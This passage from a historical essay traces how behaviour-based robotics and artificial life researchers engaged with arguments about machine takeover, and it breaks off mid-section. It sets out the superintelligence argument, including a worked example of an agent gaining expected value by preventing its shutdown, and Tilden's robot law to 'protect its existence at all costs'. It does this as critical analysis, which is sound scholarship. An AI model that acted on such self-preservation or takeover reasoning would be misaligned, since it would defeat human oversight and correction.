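# How behaviour-based robotics and artificial life researchers engaged with AI risk arguments, 1985 to 2026

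## Two movements in AI and the arguments about machine takeover

Behaviour-based robotics and artificial life are research movements that took shape in the 1980s in reaction to AI research that treated intelligence as reasoning with symbols. Behaviour-based roboticists build a robot from many simple behaviours, each linking sensors to motors, which run in parallel without a central planner. Artificial life researchers make systems that behave like living ones, in software, hardware or chemistry, and often let those systems reproduce and evolve. A separate argument, older than the computer, holds that machines could escape human control or displace people altogether. Some members of the two movements dismissed that argument, while others had warned about the dangers of their own work.

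The movements had a few main centres. Rodney Brooks began building robots controlled by layered behaviours at MIT in 1985. Luc Steels led an AI laboratory in Brussels, and a group at the University of Sussex evolved controllers for robots. Both groups worked in behaviour-based robotics and artificial life. Christopher Langton gave artificial life its name and organised its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987, and the nearby Santa Fe Institute became a centre for the field.

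### Robots that modelled the world before they moved

In the robot design that Brooks and others rejected, the machine took in sensor readings, built a model of its surroundings, worked out a plan inside the model, and only then acted. Brooks (1991) named this the sense-model-plan-act framework in *Intelligence Without Reason*. Its best-known example was Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s at SRI, a research institute in California. Shakey's television camera sent pictures to a computer elsewhere in the building, which turned them into statements of formal logic. A planning program, STRIPS, then used those statements to find a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal typed on a teletype, such as pushing a block to a new position.

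The method was slow. Hans Moravec's Cart, a camera-carrying rover at Stanford, stopped after every metre to take pictures and compute. *Rover Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1981) gave its pace as one metre every ten to fifteen minutes, or about five hours for a 20-metre course. According to Brooks, robots of this kind spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, rather than on planning.

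It was also brittle, because a plan could fail if the model behind it was wrong. Shakey's rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges, which had a different colour on each face so that the camera could find the edges, and dark baseboards marked where the walls met the floor. The Cart, by contrast, had trouble with plain objects. It tracked five to ten visual features on an ordinary chair but only two to four on a clean white cardboard obstacle. Moravec (1980) remarked in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* that it therefore did badly in the only kind of place where Shakey could work. The Cart could also lose track of its position over a long run because the shadows moved with the sun.

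Brooks was making the case for a rival approach, and Shakey has its defenders. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Shakey* that a machine that perceived, planned and then acted on its plan was revolutionary for its time, which seems fair. Better evidence against the framework comes from engineers who had no theory to defend. In the early 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA funded a vehicle that would follow a paved road by sight. The first teams tried to reconstruct the road in three dimensions and plan a path along it, but the reconstructions were sometimes absurdly wrong. Under pressure to give working demonstrations, two teams stopped reconstructing the road and succeeded by picking out the patch of the image that was road and steering to stay on it.

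Brooks drew a general view of intelligence from cases like these. A robot should be situated, meaning that it responds to the world in front of it rather than to a description, and embodied, meaning that its actions change what its own sensors pick up next. Its competence would emerge from behaviours interacting with each other and with the world, and an observer might not be able to trace it to any one part. Brooks acknowledged that there is "no a priori guarantee that this will always work", in a passage that the historical review *Intelligence without Representation* reproduces. Others doubted that robots were needed at all. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed studying complete agents in operating systems and databases, which it treated as real environments, at much less expense.

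### The tortoise and the self-copying machine

Both movements had forerunners around 1950. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots named Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He wanted to test whether rich behaviour could come from the connections between a few elements, since he could not build a model with as many parts as a brain. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes a robot with two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two "nerve cells" (vacuum tubes) and two effectors (a driving motor and a steering motor).

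That circuit produced four patterns of behaviour. In the dark, the steering motor kept rotating the front wheel and photocell while the tortoise crept forward, so it scanned the room in loops. Moderate light stopped the steering and put the driving motor on full power, so the tortoise moved towards the lamp. Very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise swerved away. When the shell touched something, a switch fed the amplifier's output back into its input. The circuit then oscillated and lost its sensitivity to light, and the tortoise alternately pushed and turned until it was free.

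Walter's tortoises behaved in ways he had not designed. He had wired a small lamp to the steering motor as an indicator, and a tortoise facing a mirror flickered and jigged because the lamp switched off when the tortoise saw it and came back on in the dark. A tortoise heading for a lamp would push lightweight obstacles out of its way and sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall, though no part of its circuit represented tidying.

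Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), counts Walter's tortoises as the first behaviour-based robots and the first use of emergence in robotics. But when he checked Walter's claims against surviving photographs, he found that some were poorly supported. The photograph of the tortoise Elsie at a mirror shows a candle on her back that is far brighter than her indicator lamp, and her track looks like ordinary light-seeking plus collisions. Walter's contemporaries mostly missed the tortoises' significance. According to *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, the machines attracted interest but had less immediate influence.

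Artificial life researchers trace their field back to the mathematician John von Neumann. By 1948 he had an abstract design for a machine that could copy itself and, through copying errors, produce more complicated descendants. Taylor and Dorin (2020) stress in *Rise of the Self-Replicators* that he wanted evolution as a means of creating automata complex enough to solve hard scientific problems.

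A machine that carries a full description of itself seems to need a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using one tape in two ways. A building unit reads the tape as instructions and constructs whatever machine they describe. A copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A control unit runs the two in order and puts the new tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three units, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape. A random change on the tape passes to every later generation. Cells use their DNA in the same two ways, though biologists had not yet worked out the details at the time.

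Von Neumann finished a detailed design only for a self-copying machine in a simulated grid of squares. The machine and its tape took up about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of his day, and nobody ran even a simplified version for about forty years. He left fuel, energy and repair for later, so the design proves that self-copying is logically possible but does not show how hard it would be with real materials.

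Evolution itself was easier to put on a computer. Nils Aall Barricelli did so in 1953, working night shifts on the machine at von Neumann's institute in Princeton. An evolutionary algorithm, in the form that engineers later adopted, runs as follows:

1. Make a population of candidate designs, often at random, each written as a string that the program can copy.
2. Try out every candidate and give it a score. The rule for scoring is the fitness function.
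3. Copy the high scorers and discard most of the rest.
4. Alter the copies slightly at random, or splice parts of two parents together.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

The engineer decides how designs are scored, and the search finds one that the engineer may not understand. Many artificial life researchers wanted to do without the scoring too. They hoped for open-ended evolution, in which new kinds of things keep appearing without a fixed target.

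### Arguments that machines could take over

The idea that machines might evolve past their makers is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out, and in June 1863 he sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines improve much faster than animals, and that usefulness to people acts on them as natural selection acts on living things, because people keep and refine the useful ones. People therefore keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler concluded that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

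Butler thought machines would probably treat humans well rather than slaughter them, at least until they could reproduce alone, because they would need humans to feed them, repair them and build new machines. He still called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this had become impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to say how seriously he meant any of this. Taylor and Dorin report that scholars disagree even on whether he was supporting Darwin or mocking him, and two years later he was describing machines as extra limbs of the human body. But whatever his tone, the letter describes how humans could come to serve machines through a long series of convenient purchases, even if no machine wanted power.

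Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited Butler but saw a different danger. By then IBM had checkers programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that as a machine learns, its operator loses track of how it reaches its conclusions. It also acts faster than people can work out what it is doing. Being able to switch it off is then little use, because nobody knows in time that they should. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He concluded that people had better be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

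In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory set to maximise output bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles. In another, a machine that learns strategy from a war game wins on points but loses the country, because the game's rules left out what the country cared about. Wiener said a machine could cause such harm by being fast and opaque, even if it was not cleverer than people in general.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement to the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good was hopeful. He thought human survival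 depended on building the machine early, and that it would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good and Walter both belonged to the Ratio Club, a small British dining club for people interested in cybernetics.

Later writers turned Good's proviso into the main problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro worked out much of the reasoning in the 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Reduced to steps, the superintelligence argument is this:

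1. People will at some point build a machine far more capable than themselves at reaching goals in the world, perhaps by way of Good's explosion.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so the machine will not become benevolent just by becoming clever.
3. Human wishes are hard to state in full, and the goal that the machine ends up with will probably differ from them.
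4. Very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources (instrumental convergence).
5. A machine that pursues those things, and is far more capable than people, will by default harm them and defeat their attempts to stop it.

The argument relies heavily on step 4, which simple arithmetic can illustrate. Suppose an agent values only the number of bottles it makes, expects to make 1,000 more if it keeps running, and sees a one per cent chance that someone will switch it off today. That risk lowers its expected output by ten bottles, so any precaution that removes the risk and reduces output by fewer than ten bottles is worth taking. The same reasoning applies to other goals and requires no fear of death, but the agent must look ahead, know about the switch, and have a goal that more running time serves. An agent whose goal covers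 only the next minute, or whose task is to shut down on request, has no such reason to prevent a shutdown.

Step 2 is weaker than it may sound, because it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones a given method of building machines would tend to produce. Any reason to expect a bad goal has to come from step 3, which is Wiener's worry applied to a much more powerful machine.

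### An abstract agent and a working mechanism

The superintelligence argument starts with an agent that has a goal and derives the consequences, without specifying what the agent consists of or how it acquired the goal. Researchers in both movements started instead with a circuit or a population of programs and asked what it would do.

Walter's tortoise shows how far apart the two starting points are. "It seeks light" describes Elsie well, but its two vacuum tubes contain no representation of light-seeking for a planner to consult. Elsie even had a kind of self-preservation. With charged batteries, the tortoise turned away from the bright lamp in its hutch. As the batteries ran down, the amplifiers weakened, the lamp no longer repelled it, and it could drive in to the charger. The scheme was unreliable, and Holland found no record of the full cycle ever succeeding. It also covered only the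 threat Walter had wired in, running out of power, so the tortoise would not have treated a hand reaching for the off switch as a threat. Someone who has spent years getting robots to do even this much may well ask where the general-purpose goal in step 4 is supposed to come from.

Evolving systems prompt a different reaction. In a population of self-copying programs, variants that last longer and copy faster become common, though none of them reasons about survival. Something that looks like instrumental convergence can then appear without planning and with very little intelligence, which is closer to Butler's worry than to Bostrom's. Someone who works with such systems has reason to fear losing control well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and may find the orthogonality thesis irrelevant.

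Defenders of the abstract argument reply to the roboticists that a machine will act as step 4 predicts, whatever its wiring, if it reliably brings about some result across many situations and finds new routes when old ones close. Brooks himself listed among the insights of the new robotics that an observer may legitimately speak of a machine's goals even when it stores no symbols for them. Elsie reliably found its way to a lamp across the room, but the two sides still disagree about whether the machines people actually build will ever pursue results this reliably over a wide enough range of situations for the argument to apply.

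## 1985 to 1991: robots without a central controller

By 1989 the group photograph of Brooks's robots at MIT showed ten machines, the smallest little more than a cubic inch in volume. Brooks called his design for controlling such robots the subsumption architecture. He and his colleague Anita Flynn explain it clearly in *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (1989), a paper they wrote to argue for sending swarms of small robots to other planets.

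The basic part is a finite state machine, a small circuit or program that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The designer wires several of these into a behaviour that connects sensors to motors, gets it working on a real robot, and then adds the next behaviour on top. The machines share no memory and exchange messages only along the wires the designer has installed. When a higher behaviour becomes active, its messages replace those of the lower one, which keeps running but temporarily has no effect.

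Lower layers do not depend on higher ones. Flynn and Brooks (1987) pointed out in *MIT Mobile Robots* that if a higher layer fails, the layers below it keep working. This is an advantage over a robot that must wait for a plan before every movement, but it holds only if the failed layer stops sending messages. A faulty layer that kept sending them would keep suppressing the layer below.

### Three layers on Allen

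Allen, the first of the robots, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and a cable to the computer that ran its control program. Its lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance. If the sum of these forces was large enough, it set the direction of movement. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody walked up to it, then moved quickly away. The layer also had a reflex that stopped the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it.

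The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so it generated a random heading, combined it with the repulsion from obstacles, and sent the result to the motors in place of the first layer's command. The third layer used the sonar to pick out a distant place and replaced the random heading with one toward it. Avoiding obstacles could still take Allen off this course, so the third layer also tracked how far the wheels had taken the robot and corrected the heading.

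A simplified example shows how the layers combined. Suppose Allen is driving straight at a wall, the repulsion from the wall has a strength of 1/d² at a distance of d metres, and the forward push is constant. These numbers do not come from the robot.

| Distance to wall | Push from wall | Total with an urge of 2 | Total with an urge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 1 forward | 4 forward |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 2 back | 1 forward |
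| 0.4 m | 6.25 | 4.25 back | 1.25 back |

With an urge of 2, Allen advances at 1 m and retreats at 0.5 m, so it hovers about 0.7 m from the wall. If someone raises the urge to 5 to make the robot bolder, Allen still advances at 0.5 m, and the pushes alone would let it get within about 0.45 m. If half a metre is the closest safe distance, only the halt reflex stops it in time. The reflex still works because nobody altered it when adding the upper layers.

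Obstacle avoidance on Allen therefore depended on tuning. It still worked after Brooks added the wander layer because he combined the pushes away from obstacles with the urge to wander, but it would protect the robot only while that urge stayed weak enough. The halt reflex was safer because no urge could outweigh it. However, the architecture did not protect the reflex, since higher layers could suppress lower ones and a designer could have wired one to suppress the reflex too.

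### Fifty-seven small machines that walk

Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed about a kilogram, took the idea much further. Its controller consisted of 57 finite state machines, 48 of which formed six copies of the same eight-machine circuit, one for each leg. Two more connected a pair of whiskers to the front legs, and two could switch off balancing in the front and back pairs of legs. Only the remaining five had any central role. Two coordinated walking, one handled steering, and two made the robot follow people.

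The central machines only made the legs lift in turn, and no part of the controller worked out where to put a foot. A raised leg automatically swung forward, and the swing made the other five legs move back a little. Those legs were on the ground, so the body moved forward. The raised leg then came down and the next one lifted.

Genghis needed more layers to walk on rough ground, and its designers could add them without changing the original ones. If a leg met a strong force before reaching its set position as the robot climbed over a pile of books, a higher layer moved that position closer to where the leg already was. This let the legs adapt to the shape of the pile. If a clumsy step tilted the body, another layer adjusted the stiffness of the legs carrying the weight. In the MIT memo version of the paper, Brooks and Flynn explained that a timer could make a leg dangling over a crevasse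 reposition itself if it met no resistance within a set time.

The top two layers kept Genghis standing still until its heat sensors detected a passing person. The very small robot then walked after the person, which Brooks and Flynn described with the words "he attacks". Two people did most of the building and debugging, and they finished the robot twelve weeks after the first idea for it, which partly explains why Brooks had so much confidence in the method.

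Other robots' combined behaviours looked more deliberate than they were. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with its whole control program on a chip of 256 logic gates. They chased moving objects but stayed a little way back, although no circuit specified a following distance. One layer drove the car towards the object, and a lower layer stopped it when anything came too close.

### What "out of control" meant

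Brooks and Flynn used "out of control" in the title of their 1989 paper to mean free of human operators on the ground. When people steer a planetary rover from Earth, minutes or hours pass between an event and their response, which is too long for a robot whose foot is slipping. A robot that reacts to its own force sensors can deal with the slip as it happens. Doing without operators would also remove much of the communications equipment and ground staff, and Brooks and Flynn expected a simpler mission to be more reliable. They did not discuss machines escaping human control in the sense that Butler or Good had in mind. Brooks published his views on that subject later.

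NASA eventually adopted a similar slogan without the provocative words "out of control". When the Sojourner rover drove onto the surface of Mars in July 1997, the agency's administrator congratulated the engineers on the first "faster, cheaper, better" mission. Brooks, who was watching at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, has described the phrase as cleaned up.

The other half of the argument was that mission planners can accept some losses if they send many cheap rovers. When they have a single expensive rover, they keep it away from rough ground, even where the science would be most interesting, because they can't risk losing it. Flynn and Brooks had already imagined sending hundreds of tiny robots to the Moon and counting the mission a success if one or two arrived, which would let the builders spend less on reliability testing.

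Brooks and Flynn's argument holds as long as the robots fail independently. If each of ten robots has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that the program they all run has a flaw that would stop every robot, the chance of losing the whole mission rises to about 5 per cent, and sending a thousand robots instead of ten would not reduce it. Mass production makes robots cheap by making them alike, which also makes shared flaws more likely to matter. Brooks and Flynn suggested giving the rovers different scientific instruments, but this would not help with a bug in the walking program.

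The argument also assumes that a broken robot merely stops being useful. If each robot has a one in a thousand chance of injuring a bystander, a thousand robots have about a 63 per cent chance of injuring at least one. Adding robots therefore raises the chance of an injury as well as the chance that the job gets done. This is hardly a fault in a paper about Mars, where there are no bystanders, but Flynn and Brooks also wanted robots cheap enough for large parts of the population to own. Swarm engineers later had to test how far they could trust large numbers of robots to provide reliability.

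### Where the designer's purpose went

Wiener had warned that people should be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. The purpose is hard to locate in Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell programmed to take empty soda cans from people's desks at MIT. One circuit drove Herbert towards anything shaped like a table. When another circuit detected a can-shaped object, which was more likely near a table, it turned the robot to face the object. The arm reached out when the robot stood still. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. None of these circuits sent the others information about what it had detected. If a person put a can into Herbert's hand, the arm would retract just as if the robot had found the can itself.

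Herbert could not go wrong in the way that Wiener's bottle factory did, because it had no stated objective to pursue too far and did not compare ways of achieving one. However, its hand would presumably have closed on a finger as readily as on a can, and the program contained no "cans only" rule that an inspector could compare with what the hand did. That intention was in Connell's head and affected the robot only through the connections he chose, so somebody had to watch the robot work to find out whether it did what he wanted.

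This was a tolerable way to check a small robot. Every connection in Genghis was an explicit wire, so a patient engineer could read the whole controller, and Brooks's group tested each layer before adding another. Both kinds of checking get harder as a robot gains layers. Eight layers can interact in 28 pairs, and eighty layers in 3,160. Wiener had also feared machines that act too fast for their operators to follow, and Brooks and Flynn proposed robots that would react that fast and work without an operator.

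Brooks himself put more weight on doing without representations. In his essay *Intelligence without Representation*, which circulated from 1987 and appeared in a journal in 1991, he argued that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligence. Müller's *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007) argues instead that Brooks's robots have about as much representation as traditional AI and differ from it by rejecting central control. The lack of central control is what matters for keeping such machines in check, because it leaves engineers no single place to look up a robot's goal or change it.

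In 1987 Flynn and Brooks described Seymour, a robot then partly built at MIT, as a "Business Bot" whose goal in life would be to make money. It would wander about selling candy and spend its takings on getting people to open doors, press lift buttons, restock its supplies and perhaps give it a tune-up. They wrote that it would manipulate people instead of objects, and they hoped it would get better at its job with experience.

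The tone is playful, and the selling would have been a set of triggered behaviours much like Herbert's. But a robot can only get better at selling if something in it records which behaviours bring in more money and favours those. That would give the robot an explicit objective and bring back Wiener's problem, in a machine that was learning which tricks work on people. By 1989 Brooks and Flynn were describing Seymour only as a robot with nine cameras and no longer mentioned candy.

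### Tilden's laws

Mark Tilden, who built robots at the University of Waterloo in Ontario and later at Los Alamos, distrusted explicit instructions even more than Brooks did. His distrust came from trying to program a robot butler in 1982. He recalled in Discover's *Biobots* that he could not come up with all the routines it needed even for a one-person flat. He asked how anyone could program a robot not to eat the book they had been reading the night before, and he once found it sucking up the cat's food. This is a household example of step 3 of the superintelligence argument, that human wishes are hard to state in full, and Tilden responded by no longer trying to state them.

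Tilden turned to small solar-powered machines with no processor and gave them priorities of their own. *The Evolution of Functional Robo-Ecologies* (Tilden, 1993), an essay for the Ars Electronica festival in Austria, set out three laws for robots, none of which mentions people. A robot "must protect its existence at all costs", must "obtain and maintain access to a power source" and must "continually search for better power sources". Tilden contrasted these with the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which rank not harming people first, obedience second and self-protection last. He wrote that Asimov's laws made good fiction but lousy robots.

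The wording softened within two years. By 1995 Tilden and the physicist Brosl Hasslacher had a version without the phrase "at all costs", in which a machine must protect its existence, take in more energy than it uses, and show directed motion. Freitas and Merkle (2004) reproduce this version in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

Both versions of Tilden's laws resemble a list of what instrumental convergence predicts, but Tilden started from survival rather than from a goal that survival would serve. He thought a machine left alone in the world had to keep itself going before it could do anything useful, and he designed circuits that tended to make it do so. His robots had no further goal and did no reasoning. The laws were guidance for the builder, and one of his walking robots could run on twelve transistors, which had no way to store them.

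His proposal for clearing minefields shows how little the first law, that a robot must protect its existence at all costs, covered in practice. In *Biomorphic Robots as a Persistent Means for Removing Explosive Mines*, Tilden (1995) proposed sending in legged robots to find mines by treading on them. A 40-pound robot could put more than 80 pounds on one leg, enough to set off a standard mine, and it would keep walking after losing limbs. Tilden explained that the robots would react to an explosion but were not intelligent enough to understand that they were in a minefield and wish they were elsewhere, so people could control them with tethers, fences or beacons.

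That form of control depends on the robot's ignorance. A robot that followed the first law and also understood mines would refuse to enter the field, and it might try to get past the fence to reach better sunlight. Tilden's robots were manageable because they lacked the knowledge of threats that step 4 of the superintelligence argument assumes an agent has.

Hasslacher and Tilden did think that self-reproduction could be dangerous even in simple machines. Freitas and Merkle quote them as saying that nobody would want robots to reproduce easily, and that self-reproduction at small scales with carbon-based materials "could be quite dangerous". Hasslacher and Tilden preferred robots that lasted for years. They made an exception for colonies of microscopic silicon tiles that would assemble copies of themselves from surrounding tiles, because they expected such colonies to grow steadily rather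 than exponentially. Freitas and Merkle observe that Hasslacher and Tilden gave no details of how the tiles would help to make more tiles.

Tilden also admitted how poorly he understood his own successes. In *The Design of "Living" Biomech Machines*, Tilden (1997) conceded that only a very complex analysis could explain how his circuits came to be so competent. In notes dated 1995 that accompany the paper, he and Hasslacher called the technology a "Black Art", but argued that they could put bounds on behaviour they could not predict. They treated a robot's controller as a set of coupled oscillators and relied on a theorem by the mathematician Maurício Peixoto, which roughly implies that typical motion on a doughnut-shaped surface settles to a fixed point or to one of a finite number of repeating cycles. A robot knocked out of its gait should therefore return to that gait or settle into another.

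The idea provides only a weak guarantee, though it is attractive and the robots did recover from being knocked about. The theorem covers two-dimensional surfaces, which can describe a pair of oscillators, but its conclusion fails in higher dimensions. The most complex robot Hasslacher and Tilden had designed contained twelve of these units. Even a perfect bound on the rhythm of the legs would not limit where the robot walked.

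### Kirsh on earwigs and people

Brooks proposed to work up from insect-like robots to human intelligence one layer at a time. He was encouraged that evolution had taken far longer to produce moving and sensing than reasoning. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same journal issue as *Intelligence without Representation*. Kirsh took Brooks's challenge to be that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. By a concept he meant, among other things, the ability to recognise what different things have in common and to consider whether something else might share it.

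Kirsh agreed that creatures can do a startling amount without concepts, and he used jigsaw puzzles to explain why. A player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at the piece and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Similarly, Kirsh argued, reflexes of the kind Brooks built can succeed as long as what the creature can perceive is enough to pick out actions that have "no irreversibly bad downstream effects".

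Much of human life does not meet the condition. Kirsh listed activities that involve predicting other agents, guarding against dangers not yet in view, taking advice, solving problems, and creating things. Even making tea involves knowing how many guests are coming and whether the tray will stay stable on the way to the parlour. In another of his examples, more relevant to safety, a child may decide not to hit a dog because it would hurt the dog. Nothing the child can see or hear at that moment shows that a dog can be hurt, so the child has to know something about dogs. Allen could avoid a person as an obstacle, but tuning could not have given it a reason to avoid hurting one.

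Advice raises a similar difficulty. People usually give it from their own point of view or from no particular one, and the listener has to translate it. A robot that responds only to what its sensors detect from where it stands cannot do this, so its designer can rewire it, but nobody can tell it that it is making a mistake.

Kirsh himself accepted that people rely on a base of dependable reflexes, and that nobody could know how far such reflexes would go until somebody had built creatures with hundreds of them. He also noticed that Brooks's robots were full of signals that varied with things in the world. On a loose definition these signals are already representations, so the two camps were closer than their slogans made them seem. Brooks's side could also reply that a finite state machine can prepare for a simple enough future. Still, Kirsh seems to have had the better of the argument.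 During the 1990s many roboticists settled on hybrids that put a planner on top of fast reactive behaviours.

To resist being switched off, an agent must foresee an event it cannot yet sense and predict what other agents will do. Kirsh, though he was not writing about dangerous machines, listed both among the things that reflexes cannot manage. If he was right, the superintelligence argument would not apply to a robot built purely on Brooks's early principles, but that robot would also fall far short of human abilities. Adding the missing abilities would give it the ones the argument assumes.

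### Yudkowsky on emergence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to develop the superintelligence argument, criticised the reasoning behind Brooks's approach in two blog posts. In "The Futility of Emergence" (2007), he complained that people call intelligence emergent as if that explained it. He argued that the word rules nothing out, because almost everything larger than a fundamental particle emerges from something smaller. He suggested deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence had lost any information. In "Selling Nonapples" (2008), he criticised people who define their method by what it rejects. He argued that a design without a central planner could be nearly anything, just as a product described only as "not an apple" could be.

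The 1989 paper gives him some support. Brooks and Flynn summed up their approach in five points, none of which gives a method for making a robot walk. In three of them they rejected planning in the traditional sense, central representation, and the practical usefulness of world models. In the other two they proposed taking biology and evolution as guides, and building complete systems that work in the real world.

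But the rest of the paper does. Yudkowsky did not object to saying that something emerges from a specific mechanism, as long as the mechanism explains it. Genghis's gait meets that condition because it comes from stated rules that yield predictions. For example, without the rule that moves the other five legs back when one leg swings forward, Genghis should lift its feet in turn but stay in place.

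Yudkowsky's criticism is more damaging to the hope that human intelligence would emerge once a robot had enough layers. Brooks could cite evolution as a precedent and had a good record with insect-like robots, but he had no mechanism to explain how this would happen. This also leaves the safety of larger robots open, because without knowing why another layer would produce understanding, he could not say what else it might produce. Tilden had already built machines whose abilities he could demonstrate but not fully explain.

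## 1987 to 1996: artificial life researchers on successors and containment

Brooks and Tilden tolerated some unpredictability in their robots because it came with a method that worked. Christopher Langton, a computer scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thought unplanned behaviour was the goal. In September 1987 he gathered about 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and others at the laboratory for the first workshop on artificial life, which lasted five days. In the preface to the proceedings (reproduced in part in jsr 2026, *An Artificial Life Anthology*), Langton said that he had kept finding interesting work by accident, often in obscure journals. He thought many participants left sharing the view that they should build from the bottom up, control things locally, and let behaviour emerge instead of specifying it.

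In *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly, one of the few journalists who attended, traces Langton's view of life to a programming job. Langton had to move a program from an obsolete mainframe to a new computer, and did so by making the new computer imitate the old one in software. Since the hardware hadn't mattered, he began to wonder whether life could also move from carbon to silicon. He later built a self-copying pattern from 94 symbols, whereas von Neumann's had needed about 200,000 squares.

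Peter Broadwell brought a simulated aquarium to the workshop. It usually settled down to half a dozen adult fish, but visitors to a graphics show had once changed its settings and left it running overnight. By morning it held sixty tiny fish of a single species, swimming in a school that Broadwell had never programmed. Kelly came to think that lifelike machines would be adaptive and creative but out of human control. He called that a great bargain, though little was at stake in the aquarium.

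Langton also thought that the criteria for fitness should emerge from the system itself, because a fixed environment produced predictable and unlifelike evolution. But an engineer who doesn't set those criteria loses most of the control over what evolves. Langton wrote in 1988 that nobody could foresee all the effects of altering living things, even in principle, and that people would be responsible for them anyway. He also asked what could justify creating life in a computer and then ending it by pulling the plug, a different concern from Wiener's earlier worry that people would turn machines off too late.

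### Moravec's heirs and Drexler's sterile machines

Hans Moravec, who had built the Stanford Cart, contributed "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway" (1989) to the proceedings. He had explained the takeover a year earlier in his book *Mind Children*. People already store much of what they know outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers, and machines do a growing share of maintaining it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next and will no longer need human bodies.

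The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, in *Narratives of Artificial Life*, points out that Moravec drew on Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that self-copying crystals were an early form of life, later displaced by protein-based life. Scientists have largely discredited the theory, but Moravec used it mainly as a precedent, and his argument doesn't depend on it. He thought a machine takeover was something to hope for. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

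Moravec argued, much as Butler had imagined, that machines would displace people because nothing would depend on people any more, even if human and machine goals never conflicted. The machines could inherit the factories, but it seems doubtful that they would carry on human culture in particular. If they copy themselves with variations and compete for materials, the lineages that last will be the ones that reproduce best, and those will keep music or kindness only if it helps them reproduce or barely hinders them.

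K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines, asked in the same volume whether machines that reproduce must also evolve. In a later summary of the argument, reproduced on the website Futurismic, he said that a system can evolve only if it regularly keeps working after small, uncoordinated changes to its structure. Organisms meet this condition, and it affects how they are organised and how they develop. Most designed machines don't meet it; if a random error makes one gear slightly larger, for example, the gear jams against its neighbour. A designer can enlarge one gear and shrink the other at the same time, but evolution would need both changes to happen together by chance. Drexler concluded, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that making a molecular replicator able to evolve would be "a distinct and challenging goal".

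Freitas and Merkle turned this into a safety rule in 2004. Von Neumann had wanted his machines to evolve, so he gave them a universal building unit and preferred a tape that listed the steps of construction to one that described the finished parts. Under Freitas and Merkle's rule, a designer who wants replicators to stay as they are should use a tape that describes the finished parts and a machine that can build very little besides itself.

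*No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* quotes and disputes Perry Metzger, who thought that getting rid of Darwinian evolution was like trying to get rid of gravitation. He held that there will be selection as long as competitors pass on their characteristics and resources run short. The reply is that the quantities matter. If a population of replicators makes a trillion copies and one in a million contains an error, there will be a million faulty machines. If one in a billion of those can still reproduce, the chance of getting even a single viable mutant is about one in a thousand, but if one in a thousand can, there will be about a thousand viable mutants. Drexler argues that good mechanical design keeps the fraction of faulty machines that can reproduce tiny, which is plausible, though somebody has to check it for each design. Freitas and Merkle cite Yudkowsky on the need for such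 an audit. They also discuss differences that one replicator could pass to the next without any change in the instructions.

Even a perfectly sterile design in this sense would limit only what the machines become. It wouldn't limit how many of them there are.

### Farmer and Belin's warning

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin wrote the field's most direct statement about danger for a symposium honouring the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers what people ought to be thinking about but weren't. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin thought the effect on humanity and the biosphere might be larger than that of nuclear weapons or the industrial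 revolution.

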